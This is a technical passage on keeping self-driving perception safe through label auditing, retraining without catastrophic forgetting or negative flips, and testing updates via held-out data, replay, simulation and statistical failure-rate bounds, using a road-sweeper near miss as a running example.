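Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how good the labels in public driving data are. They had annotators search the images again for every visible object, and at least 11 people then judged each object's category. Experts checked samples of the old and new labels:

| | Original labels | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
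| KITTI: objects missing | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes: objects missing | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| KITTI: wrong category | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Cityscapes: wrong category | 2.4% | 3.9% |

The 41.5% figure overstates KITTI's problems because it includes objects in regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care", often because the objects there were small and far away. If only objects at least 40 pixels high with strong agreement between annotators are counted, the missing objects equal 2.4% of the original labels. The rates for wrong categories have margins of about two percentage points either way, and the differences between old and new are too small to mean much.

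Missing labels are therefore the more common problem. They also matter for safety, and they are hard to find because a reviewer has to search the whole image. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues studied only the pedestrians in KITTI and found that at least 18% had missing or badly placed boxes, even after excluding small, doubtful and "don't care" cases.

Wrong labels also distort tests. One detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored 78.5 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. It scored 27.3 against the new labels, partly because they changed what counts as an object. Another detector, not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its "false" detections were real objects that the first annotators had left out. A model that learns its annotators' omissions will score well on any test they labelled.

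### What voting can fix

A common safeguard is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose three reviewers independently choose between two labels, and each is wrong 5% of the time. That matches the 95% accuracy that, according to one of Saeeda's interviewees, annotation companies said they wanted. The majority is wrong when two or three of the reviewers are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

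Voting has removed more than four-fifths of the errors, but this calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to label every vehicle standing at the kerb as a parked car. All three reviewers then mislabel the sweeper, and voting can't correct the error. If such an instruction causes errors on 2% of objects, the overall error rate with three reviewers is about 2.7%. With 11 reviewers, the independent errors almost disappear, but the overall rate falls only to about 2%.

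Vague labeling instructions are easier to catch than wrong ones. Saeeda and colleagues heard about guidelines 140 pages long, and about a project that told annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians without defining relevance. Annotators interpret such instructions differently, so their votes differ. When an instruction is clear but wrong, annotators tend to agree, and the team may take this as evidence that the labels are good.

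Annotators with good instructions can still all make the same error if the data they label is bad. A lidar scans a scene bit by bit, so it records different parts of a moving vehicle at slightly different times and positions. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that this had put boxes in public data sets up to 2.5 metres out of place, with fast-moving objects the worst affected. Adding annotators would be unlikely to help, because they would all see the same distorted points.

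Splitting the question in two can help when an object is hard to label. Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people whether an object was a real human and 11 people what the person was doing. They multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "standing or walking" to estimate the probability that the object was a pedestrian. In a hypothetical case where 10 of 11 people see a human and 9 of 11 see someone walking, the estimate is 0.91 × 0.82, or about 0.74. The object would count as a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8, so the choice of threshold needs a reason too. When people disagreed strongly, the researchers collected 11 more answers to each question.

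This raised the average time per object from 38 to 78 seconds, but the faster method, with a single question and 11 answers, gave such uncertain probability estimates that many objects landed on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed. An operator that hurriedly relabels its whole archive after an incident could easily make the classifier worse.

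To catch an error that reviewers share, the team needs evidence that does not depend on the instructions they all followed. A reviewer who has not seen the instructions can label a small sample from scratch. Later frames of the recording also often provide this evidence, as they did for the sweeper, but they can reveal things that the car could not have known at the time. *AutoVDC* counts labels on almost completely hidden objects as errors for camera-based detection. If a builder's skip hid the sweeper entirely in some frames, labelling those frames "road sweeper" would train the classifier to guess.

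### Labels from larger models

Large offline models now do much of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33–36% reduction in manual work, with nearly the same accuracy as fully manual labelling, when a model outlines objects and human reviewers check the outlines. They also warn that these models make unpredictable errors, which slow human review.

Automatic labels can make a detector much less accurate on new categories than human labels would. Liang and colleagues trained a detector on automatic labels for five unfamiliar categories, including trailers and construction vehicles. Its average precision on them was 12.0, compared with 24.1 for a detector trained on the full set of human labels. Those human labels cost about $1,005 per category, while the automatic ones required no human work. Training on just 50 human labels per category gave a similar score of 12.8, so automatic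 labels are useful for a first attempt at recognising sweepers. For construction vehicles, perhaps the category closest to sweepers, the detector scored 5.7 with automatic labels and 22.6 with the full set of human labels. These results are from 2024, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

A classifier trained on automatic labels also learns the labelling model's mistakes. If the offline model mislabels sweepers as parked cars, it makes that error in every clip, as a team of annotators would if they all followed the same bad instruction. Human review should catch this, but one of Saeeda's interviewees described tools that "rubber-stamped labels" and annotators who trusted them too much.

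Penquitt and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by showing some annotators a proposed category and others none. For kitchen objects in a general image collection, seeing the proposal made annotators about 17 percentage points more likely to choose that category. The increase was about 6 points in Cityscapes, and there was none in KITTI. A fleet operator therefore can't assume a standard size for the effect, but it can measure its own by hiding the proposed label on a small sample of clips.

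Software that searches for label errors misses many of them. In the pedestrian study, detectors failed to find up to 66% of the known errors. In the 2026 study, several specialised methods that had done well on errors planted by researchers all did poorly on real ones. A simple ranking by the detector's confidence did better than any of them, but at its best setting on Cityscapes it found only 44% of the errors, and only 28% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Such a tool can help reviewers decide where to start, but if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

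### The data set as a safety-critical part

If a wrong label can cause a crash, it makes sense to manage labels as carefully as other safety-critical parts. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, sets out a lifecycle for managing data sets this way. Abbaspour and colleagues describe six stages: setting requirements, designing the data set, building it, verifying that it meets the requirements, validating that it suits its purpose, and maintaining it. Relabelling after an incident is part of maintenance. If a category is missing, however, the team goes back to the requirements, because they were incomplete.

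The specification also lists properties a data set should have, such as accuracy, completeness, independence and traceability. Independence means, for example, that consecutive frames of the same video should not be split between the training set and the test set. If the sweeper clip were split this way, memorizing that particular sweeper would raise the classifier's test score.

ISO/PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis of the data set's requirements, design and construction. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four methods, all from older branches of safety engineering:

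- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data. For sweepers, this might lead to "no sweepers at night" or "wrong label while stationary".
- Fault tree analysis begins with a hazard, such as a collision with a sweeper, and works backwards to possible causes in the data.
- Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from a possible fault, such as a missing label, to its effect on the car.
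- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions between parts of the system, including the training process.

The first and last methods are better for finding unexpected problems, but they depend heavily on expert judgement. A fault tree must start from a known hazard, and failure mode analysis can miss faults that are dangerous only in combination, as with the telephone pole. Saeeda and colleagues identified 18 recurring types of annotation error, and a safety expert at a carmaker thought the list could be a catalogue for failure mode analysis and for tracing the causes of perception failures.

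These methods are useful only if they produce good requirements. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' examples, a data set must contain at least 10,000 images, all labeled. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels. But a large enough, fully labeled set passes even if every sweeper in it is labeled "parked car", because the rule checks only whether labels exist. A requirement for accuracy would need a measured error rate, but Abbaspour and colleagues found no quantified label audit in the publications that introduced KITTI, nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset.

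Traceability depends on what the reviewer writes down. Waymo's telephone-pole filing is a partial model. It records that the company's Field Safety Committee began overseeing the analysis the day after the crash, and that its Safety Board decided on 5 June that the old combination of software and map warranted a report. However, the field for the cause is blank, so part of the reason for the decision is missing.

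A useful record of a corrected label would include the old and new categories, the reviewers' names, any disagreement between them, the evidence they used and the versions of the guidelines and category list. Annotation teams often keep much less. One of Saeeda's interviewees explained that in-house teams may pass on instructions in meetings, and that people soon forget them. If the rule about vehicles at the kerb later proves wrong, a team that recorded the version of its guidelines can find every label made under that rule without searching the whole archive again.

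## Retraining without losing what already worked

After a team corrects its road sweeper labels, it still has to change the software. It can train a new classifier from scratch on all its data, or fine-tune the current one by continuing its training, mostly on the new examples. It can also freeze the current classifier and train a small added module, often called an adapter, that adjusts the network's internal signals. Or an engineer can write a rule by hand, for example that any large vehicle with a flashing amber beacon counts as moving.

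| Option | Cost and speed | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining | Slowest and most expensive, and the team must still have the old data | Any output may change |
| Fine-tuning | Much cheaper and faster | Any output may change |
| Added module | Cheap, with few parameters to train | Engineers can switch it off to restore the old behaviour, but while it is on any output may change |
| Hand-written rule | Hours or days, with no training | Engineers can read the rule and list where it applies |

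The beacon rule is attractive as a stopgap, but it misses a sweeper whose beacon is off and makes the car wait behind a parked breakdown truck. Each exception needs another rule, and the rules start to interfere with one another. Uber's software, which restricted the "pedestrian" label to people near crosswalks, shows how badly a simple restriction can fail in situations its designers didn't anticipate.

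For a lasting fix, most teams will want to train the classifier itself to recognize sweepers. But this training can make it worse at classifying other things.

### Why a few examples can do so much damage

A neural network uses the same weights to help it recognise sweepers, vans and pedestrians, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the examples it is given. If those examples include no vans, nothing stops a change that makes vans harder to recognise.

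A toy classifier with two weights shows how this happens. It calculates a score, a × boxiness + b × movement, and labels the object "working vehicle" if the score is above zero and "parked" otherwise. At first a = −1 and b = 2. A slow sweeper with boxiness 1 and movement 0.2 scores −0.6, so the classifier wrongly labels it parked. Training on the sweeper alone raises each weight in proportion to its input, say to a = 0.2 and b = 2.24. The sweeper now scores about 0.65 and is labeled correctly. But the score of a parked van with boxiness 1 and no movement has risen from −1 to 0.2, so the van is now labeled a working vehicle. If the training examples had included parked vans, the classifier could have learned to label both correctly by relying more on movement, with weights such as a = −1 and b = 6. The sweeper would then score 0.2 and the van would stay at −1.

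When a network's categories share millions of weights, training it on a new category can make it worse at recognizing others that look nothing like the new one. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *CL3DOD*, Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured it in a lidar detector. They trained the detector on cars, trailers and construction vehicles from nuScenes, a public driving data set, and it scored 46.3 out of 100 for average precision. They then fine-tuned it on buses, trucks and pedestrians, and its score on the first three categories fell to 8.2. After another round, on motorcycles, bicycles and roadside objects, it scored zero on all six earlier categories.

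Part of the cause was the missing labels described earlier, since each round labelled only the new categories. Khan and colleagues used the previous version of the detector to label the old categories, and trained the new version to respond to them much as the previous one did. After the second round, this kept the first three categories at 45.9 and brought the new ones to 68.8, close to the 69.8 the detector reached on the new ones when it had labels for all six. The method worked less well on KITTI, where the score on easy examples of the old categories still fell from 79.0 to 66.2.

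Freezing the old network and adding to it prevented forgetting at first, but the detector learned the new nuScenes categories poorly, scoring 22.0. By the third round, the score on even the first three categories had dropped to 15.5. This suggests that a design that preserves old knowledge through one update may not do so through the next.

### AIDE and replay

AIDE, Liang and colleagues' automated data engine, finds a missing category, retrieves images that probably contain it, updates the detector with automatic labels and checks the result. Without automatic labels for the known categories, average precision on those categories was 1.6. With them it was 26.6, which was still a loss of 3.3 points to forgetting. Labeling the known categories also raised the score on the new ones from 8.1 to 12.0, probably because the detector had to learn to distinguish new categories from known ones.

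In the checking step, a language model writes descriptions of varied scenes that include the new category, the system fetches matching images, and people judge the detections. Liang and colleagues labelled ten images that the detector had got wrong and retrained it. This raised precision on the new categories to 14.2 and left it at 26.6 on the known ones. But they added only one category at a time, and an operator that adds one every month could not accept losing three points each time.

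Another defence is replay, mixing stored examples from the old training data into each round of new training. Like the parked vans in the toy classifier, these examples penalise any change that would cause the classifier to get them wrong. Replay takes less computation than full retraining because a sample of the archive may be enough. A random sample will contain few rare hazards, though, so it makes sense to keep those deliberately.

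In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used replay to retrain a system that monitors the processor and memory use of seven server programs and flags unusual behaviour. The programs run an automated valet-parking service for four small driverless vehicles. The system's F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69. A software update then changed what normal behaviour looked like, and the score fell to 0.52. After the researchers retrained the system on 60% new data and 40% old, it scored 0.65 on new data and 0.69 on old data.

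The result is encouraging, but it covers one update on one test system, and the "expert feedback" consisted of labels already known to be correct. Weiß and colleagues chose the 60/40 split by trial. The system learned the new behaviour and kept the old, but they reported no comparison without replay, so it is unclear how much replay contributed.

### Negative flips

An overall accuracy score is a poor way to find out whether an update has broken anything. Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier label the same 10,000 test items. The old one gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,600, which looks like a gain of 100:

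| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

The new version has repaired 250 items and broken 150. The broken ones are negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all the items:

150 / 10,000 = 1.5%

The same gain of 100 correct classifications could have come from fixing 100 errors and adding none, or from fixing 500 and adding 400, and accuracy would be identical in both cases.

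The flip rate also doesn't measure how much harm the new errors would do. Suppose all 250 repaired items are parked vans that the old version mistook for working vehicles, so the car waited behind them unnecessarily. Of the 150 broken items, 140 are errors of the same kind, and the other ten are school buses with flashing lights that the new version labels as ordinary buses. If an unnecessary wait counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed school bus as 50, the repairs remove 250 units and the new errors add 140 + 10 × 50 = 640, so the new version is less safe even though it makes fewer errors.

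People can reasonably disagree about the weight of 50, but in this example the update does net harm whenever a missed school bus is considered worse than 11 unnecessary waits. A fuller calculation would also adjust for how often each situation occurs on the road, because test sets usually contain a higher share of rare cases than everyday driving does.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate. The work was done at Amazon on ordinary image classification, motivated by the example of a photo app that makes new mistakes on old photos. The researchers compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the images one network was right and the other was wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause new errors on about 5.2% of the images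 without improving overall accuracy. Many different sets of weights give the same accuracy but produce errors on different images.

Negative flips, which are images the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, are a serious drawback of full retraining. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the new network had twice as many training images per category as the old one. Its error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of the test images were negative flips. Starting from the old network's weights didn't prevent flips either.

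Engineers can't yet reliably predict which items will flip, so they still have to run both versions on the same items and compare the answers. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many images that did not flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined the same problem in language models and found no universal predictor.

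### Constraining the update

Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, trains the new network to match the old network's outputs as well as the correct labels, and puts extra weight on images that the old network got right. The total penalty is:

label error + λ × Σ (α + β × r) × d

Here r is 1 if the old network got the image right and 0 otherwise, d is the distance between the two networks' outputs, and λ sets the strength of the whole constraint. With α = 1 and β = 5, the constraint weights images the old network got right six times as heavily as the others. These settings cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation, with β = 0, reduced the negative flip rate only to 3.90%. Raising β to 20 gave a negative flip rate of 6.94% and an error rate of 33.55%, both worse than with no constraint.

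The method helped much less when the new network had more categories than the old one. When the number of categories grew from 500 to 1,000, 8.05% of the images from the original 500 went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, and focal distillation reduced this only to about 7.1%. This is a problem for the sweeper fix, which also adds a category.

Other methods also limit the change. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trains the new model under a cap on the negative flip rate, sometimes zero. It also describes systems that keep the old model alongside the new one and choose between their answers for each item, which in a car would mean running two models at once. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites work by Schumann and colleagues that blends the old and new weights. Hu and colleagues constrain a driving policy by predicted danger,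 using a training method that lowers the value of actions with a high risk signal and penalizes any safety violation so heavily that good progress elsewhere cannot make up for it.

All these constraints involve a compromise, because the old classifier is wrong about sweepers and training that keeps the new one close to it everywhere also preserves some of that error.

### ContinualDrive

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, tested several kinds of update on driving planners. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, starts with a planner that stands for the version in service. It then updates the planner seven times, each time on recordings from a different group of situations, such as following another vehicle or waiting for a pedestrian. The main experiments covered two planners and four methods:

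- full fine-tuning of all the weights;
- adapters, which make up about 1.6% of one planner's parameters and 0.6% of the other's;
- adapters with replay of 512 stored examples from each earlier group;
- adapters with gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that would most affect responses to earlier groups.

Li and colleagues ran each combination three times, twice with the groups in one order and once in reverse, for a total of 24 runs. They compared each final version with the planner it started from in closed-loop simulation, and none was measurably better. The 12 final versions of one planner, PlanTF, failed 146 times in total on scenarios that the starting version had passed, and passed 56 times on scenarios it had failed.

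The other planner, Diffusion Planner, began with a score of 0.823 and passed 48 of 56 scenarios. The results of its first run with each method differed widely:

| Method | Final score | Passes lost | Passes gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

Adapters alone gave no protection, even though over 99% of the planner's weights stayed frozen. Most of the damage came from the last update, on a group named "stationary", which harmed the planner's predictions for the other groups about twice as much with adapters as with full fine-tuning. In runs where other updates followed it, the next one undid most of the damage. In those runs, a team that tested only the final version would have missed the bad intermediate version, which a real fleet might have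 been using on the road.

Replay and projection prevented this collapse when another group came first, but not when "stationary" did. Both methods began with the second update, and neither used any of the starting planner's training data. An operator that uses replay should therefore keep examples from the original training set as well as from recent updates.

Li and colleagues also trained each planner once on all seven groups mixed together. With adapters, Diffusion Planner scored 0.822, almost exactly its original score, compared with 0.318 when it was updated on the groups in sequence. With full fine-tuning, PlanTF scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 in sequence, but this was still below its original 0.528. Updating in sequence caused much of the damage, but training on all the groups at once didn't produce an improvement.

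ContinualDrive used existing recordings from nuPlan, a public data set, rather than new data from a working fleet. Li and colleagues divided the recordings into groups and presented them in sequence. The recordings showed expert driving, so the updates did not target known failures, and an operator correcting a specific error might gain more. The planners also received the positions of objects directly, so the results may not apply to classifiers. Some groups were odd, such as the one for picking up and dropping off passengers, which contained only car-park scenes in training but mostly real pick-ups and drop-offs in testing.

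The small set of test scenarios could reliably detect only large changes, of about 0.14 to 0.17 points, so finding no measurable improvement did not rule out a smaller one. But Li and colleagues tested eight of the final versions on a set more than ten times larger, and all eight scored below the planner they started from, including the two that had looked slightly better.

Other small modules may do better. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA, a common method that learns compact corrections to existing weights, had difficulty adapting general vision-language models to driving scenes. The paper's alternative chooses among several "driving experts" based on visibility, traffic and the question the model is asked, and it reduced forgetting. In ContinualDrive, LoRA damaged Diffusion Planner less than ordinary adapters did, and in two of three orders the final score was within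 0.03 points of the starting score.

### Too much weight on the latest incident

Filling the training set with sweepers after a near miss can distort the classifier even if every label is correct, because a classifier also learns how common each category is. Suppose the city has 1,000 parked vans for every sweeper, and the camera gets a poor view of an object. A sweeper is 20 times as likely as a van to look like this. The odds that the object is a sweeper are then 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. If the training set contains one sweeper for every ten vans, the classifier learns odds of 20 to 10 for the same view and gives "sweeper" a score of about 67%. Cars across the fleet then start waiting behind parked vans that have been misclassified as sweepers.

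Some over-representation of sweepers in the training data is still sensible, because the classifier would otherwise hardly see any, and because hitting one is worse than waiting behind a van. Engineers can then rescale the scores to match the real frequencies and set the car's level of caution explicitly. If the caution depends on the training mix instead, it changes whenever someone adds more clips.

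The team can also fix the incident without fixing the weakness behind it. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two collisions can look the same in the results even though the software recognised the hazard too late in one and attended to the wrong part of the scene in the other. Retraining on generated collisions may improve performance on a narrow set of them and leave the cause untouched. Their system first examines which parts of the image influenced the decision, how uncertain the decision was, and how steady the steering and braking were. It then generates scenarios aimed at that weakness. They report more robust driving, but the results come from simulation.

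For the sweeper, this means varying whatever might have caused the error. If the classifier relied on seeing no movement, the new examples should include sweepers at several speeds and vans that really are parked. More clips of the same sweeper in the same street would mostly teach the classifier to recognise that street.

There is no standard number of examples for a rare case. Liang and colleagues trained detectors with different numbers of human labels per category and got very different average precision scores:

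| Category | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic cone | 12.9 | 21.4 | 28.5 | 42.2 |
| Construction vehicle | 3.4 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| Trailer | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 13.6 |

At the study's price of $0.06 a box, the full sets averaged nearly 17,000 boxes per category. Fifty labels took the detector about two-thirds of the way to its full score on cones, which look much alike, but were nearly useless for trailers, which come in many shapes. Sweepers are probably closer to construction vehicles, whose score fell slightly between 20 and 50 labels. A team can make the same kind of table for its own category and keep collecting labels as long as the score is clearly rising.

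A fleet that collects 24 clips a week, as in the earlier example, would need a little over two weeks to record 50 encounters and almost ten months to record 1,000. A single clip contains hundreds of frames, so the team could have 1,000 labelled images on the first day, but they would all show the same few sweepers.

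## Testing an update before release

Suppose the team has retrained its classifier on the corrected sweeper clips and wants to replace version 11 with version 12. The team normally tests version 12 on recordings, then in simulation, then on the car's own computer, and finally on tracks and public roads. The early tests are cheap and can cover thousands of cases in an afternoon. The later tests cover far fewer cases, but they include things that recordings leave out, such as how a cyclist reacts when the car slows down.

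### Recordings kept out of training

Held-out data are labelled recordings that the team did not use for training. The team uses them to estimate how often the classifier is right in situations like the ones recorded. They don't show how the car would drive, and they cover a rare hazard only if someone has added examples of it.

The team can test the repair by running version 12 on the original near miss, but if that clip or neighbouring frames were in the training data, a correct label may only mean that the network has memorised that sweeper. Footage of the same sweeper on the same street a day later has the same problem, as does a simulated scene that engineers built from the original clip by changing the weather. The team should therefore divide its clips into training and test sets by machine, street and date before training starts. ContinualDrive similarly takes no test samples from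 logs that supplied training samples.

If the team has only one recording of an incident, it can train on similar events from the archive and keep the original for the test. Passing that test is better evidence than passing on a clip used in training, but it is only one success.

Held-out data also become less reliable with use. Suppose the team trains 20 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. If all 20 are tested on the same 100 clips, the best will score about 95% by luck. The team can get a fairer figure by testing the chosen candidate on a second set of clips that nobody used before the choice was made.

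Most teams also keep a library of past incidents and run every new version on it, as Tesla did with its unit tests. This is a good way to catch old faults that have come back. Passing these tests is weak evidence about anything else, partly because most of the library has probably been used in training at some point.

Engineers compare the two versions item by item to find negative flips, which are items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, but some flips come from randomness in training. In ContinualDrive's main run, an update to the planner PlanTF changed the result on 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it was trained on, while the pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Li and colleagues also found that two runs of the same method with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. A team that trains its candidate twice can see how many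 flips to expect by chance, but every dangerous flip still needs a review, even if chance caused it.

Testing on a type of situation that was left out of every update also helps. ContinualDrive leaves out high-speed driving. Diffusion Planner, updated with replay of old examples, kept its performance fairly well on the groups it had trained on, but its average path error at high speed rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of the rise came with the first update, when the researchers also stopped averaging the planner's weights, so the new data may not be the only cause.

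### Replaying a log

In log replay, engineers feed a recorded drive to the new software and note what it would have done. The test works only until the new software would have acted differently from the old.

In the sweeper log, version 11 drove on and then braked hard. Suppose version 12 recognises the sweeper three seconds earlier and starts to slow down. The recording still shows the street from where version 11 took the car, so version 12 has to respond to a situation it would have avoided. The van behind also moves as it did behind version 11, although it might have run into a car that slowed earlier. Replay can therefore show that version 12 labels the sweeper correctly and begins to brake, but not that the rest of the manoeuvre is safe.

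The same problem arises when engineers judge a safety monitor, a program that can overrule the planned path. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that if the monitor lets the car continue, engineers can usually tell from the next few seconds whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. To decide which, someone has to reconstruct the drive without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use. In their invented log, the monitor brakes for objects 23.1 and 22.4 metres away at almost the same closing speed, but the first intervention counts as correct and the second as a false alarm.

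Replay can also mislead when engineers use it to score driving. A common score measures how far the planned path is from the one the recorded driver took. Li and colleagues checked what would happen if an operator approved every update that improved this score. Two variants of the rule each approved six of PlanTF's 12 final versions, seven in all. In closed-loop simulation, all seven drove worse than the planner they were meant to replace, three of them by more than the margin of error. In one case, the planned paths moved 1.5 metres closer to the recorded driver's while the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454, although this drop was within the margin of error.

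The replay score flagged all four of Diffusion Planner's collapses. Developers can use it to reject bad updates with little computation, but a good replay score shouldn't be enough to approve an update.

### Simulated traffic that reacts

The simplest closed-loop simulation lets the car choose its own path but replays other road users' recorded movements. A more realistic kind makes them respond according to rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

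Li and colleagues tested updates with both recorded and reactive traffic. After updates with adapters, PlanTF's score fell by 0.150 points when traffic repeated its recorded movements, but by only 0.057 when traffic reacted to the car. After full fine-tuning, Diffusion Planner's score fell by 0.286 with recorded traffic and 0.390 with reactive traffic, so reactive traffic does not always reduce the loss. Even in the reactive version, only vehicles responded to the car, so a simulated pedestrian would keep walking whatever the car did.

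ContinualDrive's main tests used eight scenarios per group, which was enough to detect only large changes. Li and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a change of 0.05 points would take 63 to 90 scenarios per group.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that scenario tests can't cover every combination of speed, weather and position, and that covering a large share of them doesn't give an estimate of risk. They also found no rigorous way to convert a simulator's realism into a margin of error. A team can compare simulated drives with real ones, but it will have little real data for the dangerous cases it most wants to simulate.

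### The car's computer, tracks and public roads

Hardware tests run the new software on the car's computer. A new classifier may give the right labels but take longer to calculate them, and a change in timing can affect the planner even if the planner itself is unchanged. At 30 km/h, the car travels 0.8 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and in the near miss the car stopped only half a metre short of the sweeper. These tests can reveal late outputs, memory faults and lost messages, but they don't make the recorded or simulated traffic more realistic.

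On a closed track, engineers can test real brakes and sensors against a real sweeper and repeat the dangerous manoeuvre without putting the public at risk. However, 40 successful runs with one hired sweeper mostly show that the car can handle that sweeper. The engineers also choose what happens on the track, so the car encounters few unexpected events.

Shadow mode tests version 12 on a wider variety of real street scenes than replay does. It gives a good estimate of how often version 12 labels sweepers and parked vans correctly, because later frames usually reveal what the object was. Like replay, though, it is a weaker test of driving, because version 11 is in control and the recording shows only the results of version 11's decisions.

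In supervised driving, version 12 controls the car while a trained driver watches and can take over, so its decisions now affect real road users. If the driver takes over early, nobody sees how the situation would have ended. A driver who trusts the car too much may not take over at all. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, for example, had an operator at the wheel. Supervised driving also produces few examples of a rare hazard. If a fleet of 1,000 cars meets 30 sweepers a week, ten test cars will meet about one every three weeks.

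### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose the car fails with probability p each time it meets a sweeper, and the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound. For small numbers of encounters, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n. A fleet that meets 30 sweepers a week would progress as follows:

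| Clean encounters | Time needed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 week | 9.5% |
| 300 | 10 weeks | 1% |
| 3,000 | 100 weeks | 0.1% |

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which takes almost two years. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 encounters in total. Passing a single test, such as the original near miss, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

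The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires a judgement, made before the test, about how safe the car was likely to be.

The encounters also have to be independent. If the fleet keeps meeting the same 12 sweepers, a classifier that recognises one of them on Monday will probably recognise it again on Tuesday. In the worst case, the 3,000 encounters count as only 12 trials, and the upper bound is 22%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors can make cautious claims when they doubt that their tests are independent. A simpler check is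 to count the separate machines and streets as well as the encounters.

The numbers are much larger for fatal crashes because these are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. According to Zhao and colleagues' account of the study, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it was 20% safer, if some fatalities occurred, would take about 5 billion miles. A fleet that drives 3 million km a week would need almost three years for the first figure and about 51 years for the second, without changing its software in that time, so the operator has to rely on other evidence as well.

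Developers can also test difficult scenarios deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. They then need to weight the results by how often each situation occurs on the road. Suppose version 12 fails 5 of 100 tests in which a sweeper swings out, and none of 100 in which the sweeper stays by the kerb. If only 1% of real encounters involve swinging out, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 5%, or 1 in 2,000. But the failure rate at the kerb could still be as high as about 3%, even after 100 tests without a failure. Nearly all real encounters are of that kind, so the easy cases need more tests than their difficulty suggests.

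In 2025, Zhao and colleagues gave another reason to consider how often a fault causes a failure. An older study of large IBM programs found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of these faults without making the software much safer.

### How much of the old record counts

Version 11 has driven many millions of kilometres. If that record counted as evidence for version 12, the operator would need far less new testing.

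*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that the usual statistical methods assume an unchanged failure rate, so any change to the software or its surroundings is taken to invalidate the evidence from earlier operation. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) is slightly less strict and warns that miles driven before an update "may no longer indicate safety quality". *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* raises a similar problem with crash statistics, which is that an update can introduce a serious fault that no earlier data reflect.

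Operators usually argue that if a change is limited and regression tests find no harm, most of the old safety record still applies. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise described how it had built, tested and released a fix within two days after one of its cars hit a bus. Two days of testing can show that a specific fault is gone, but it can't produce a new safety record for everything else the car does, so a release that fast has to rely on the old record.

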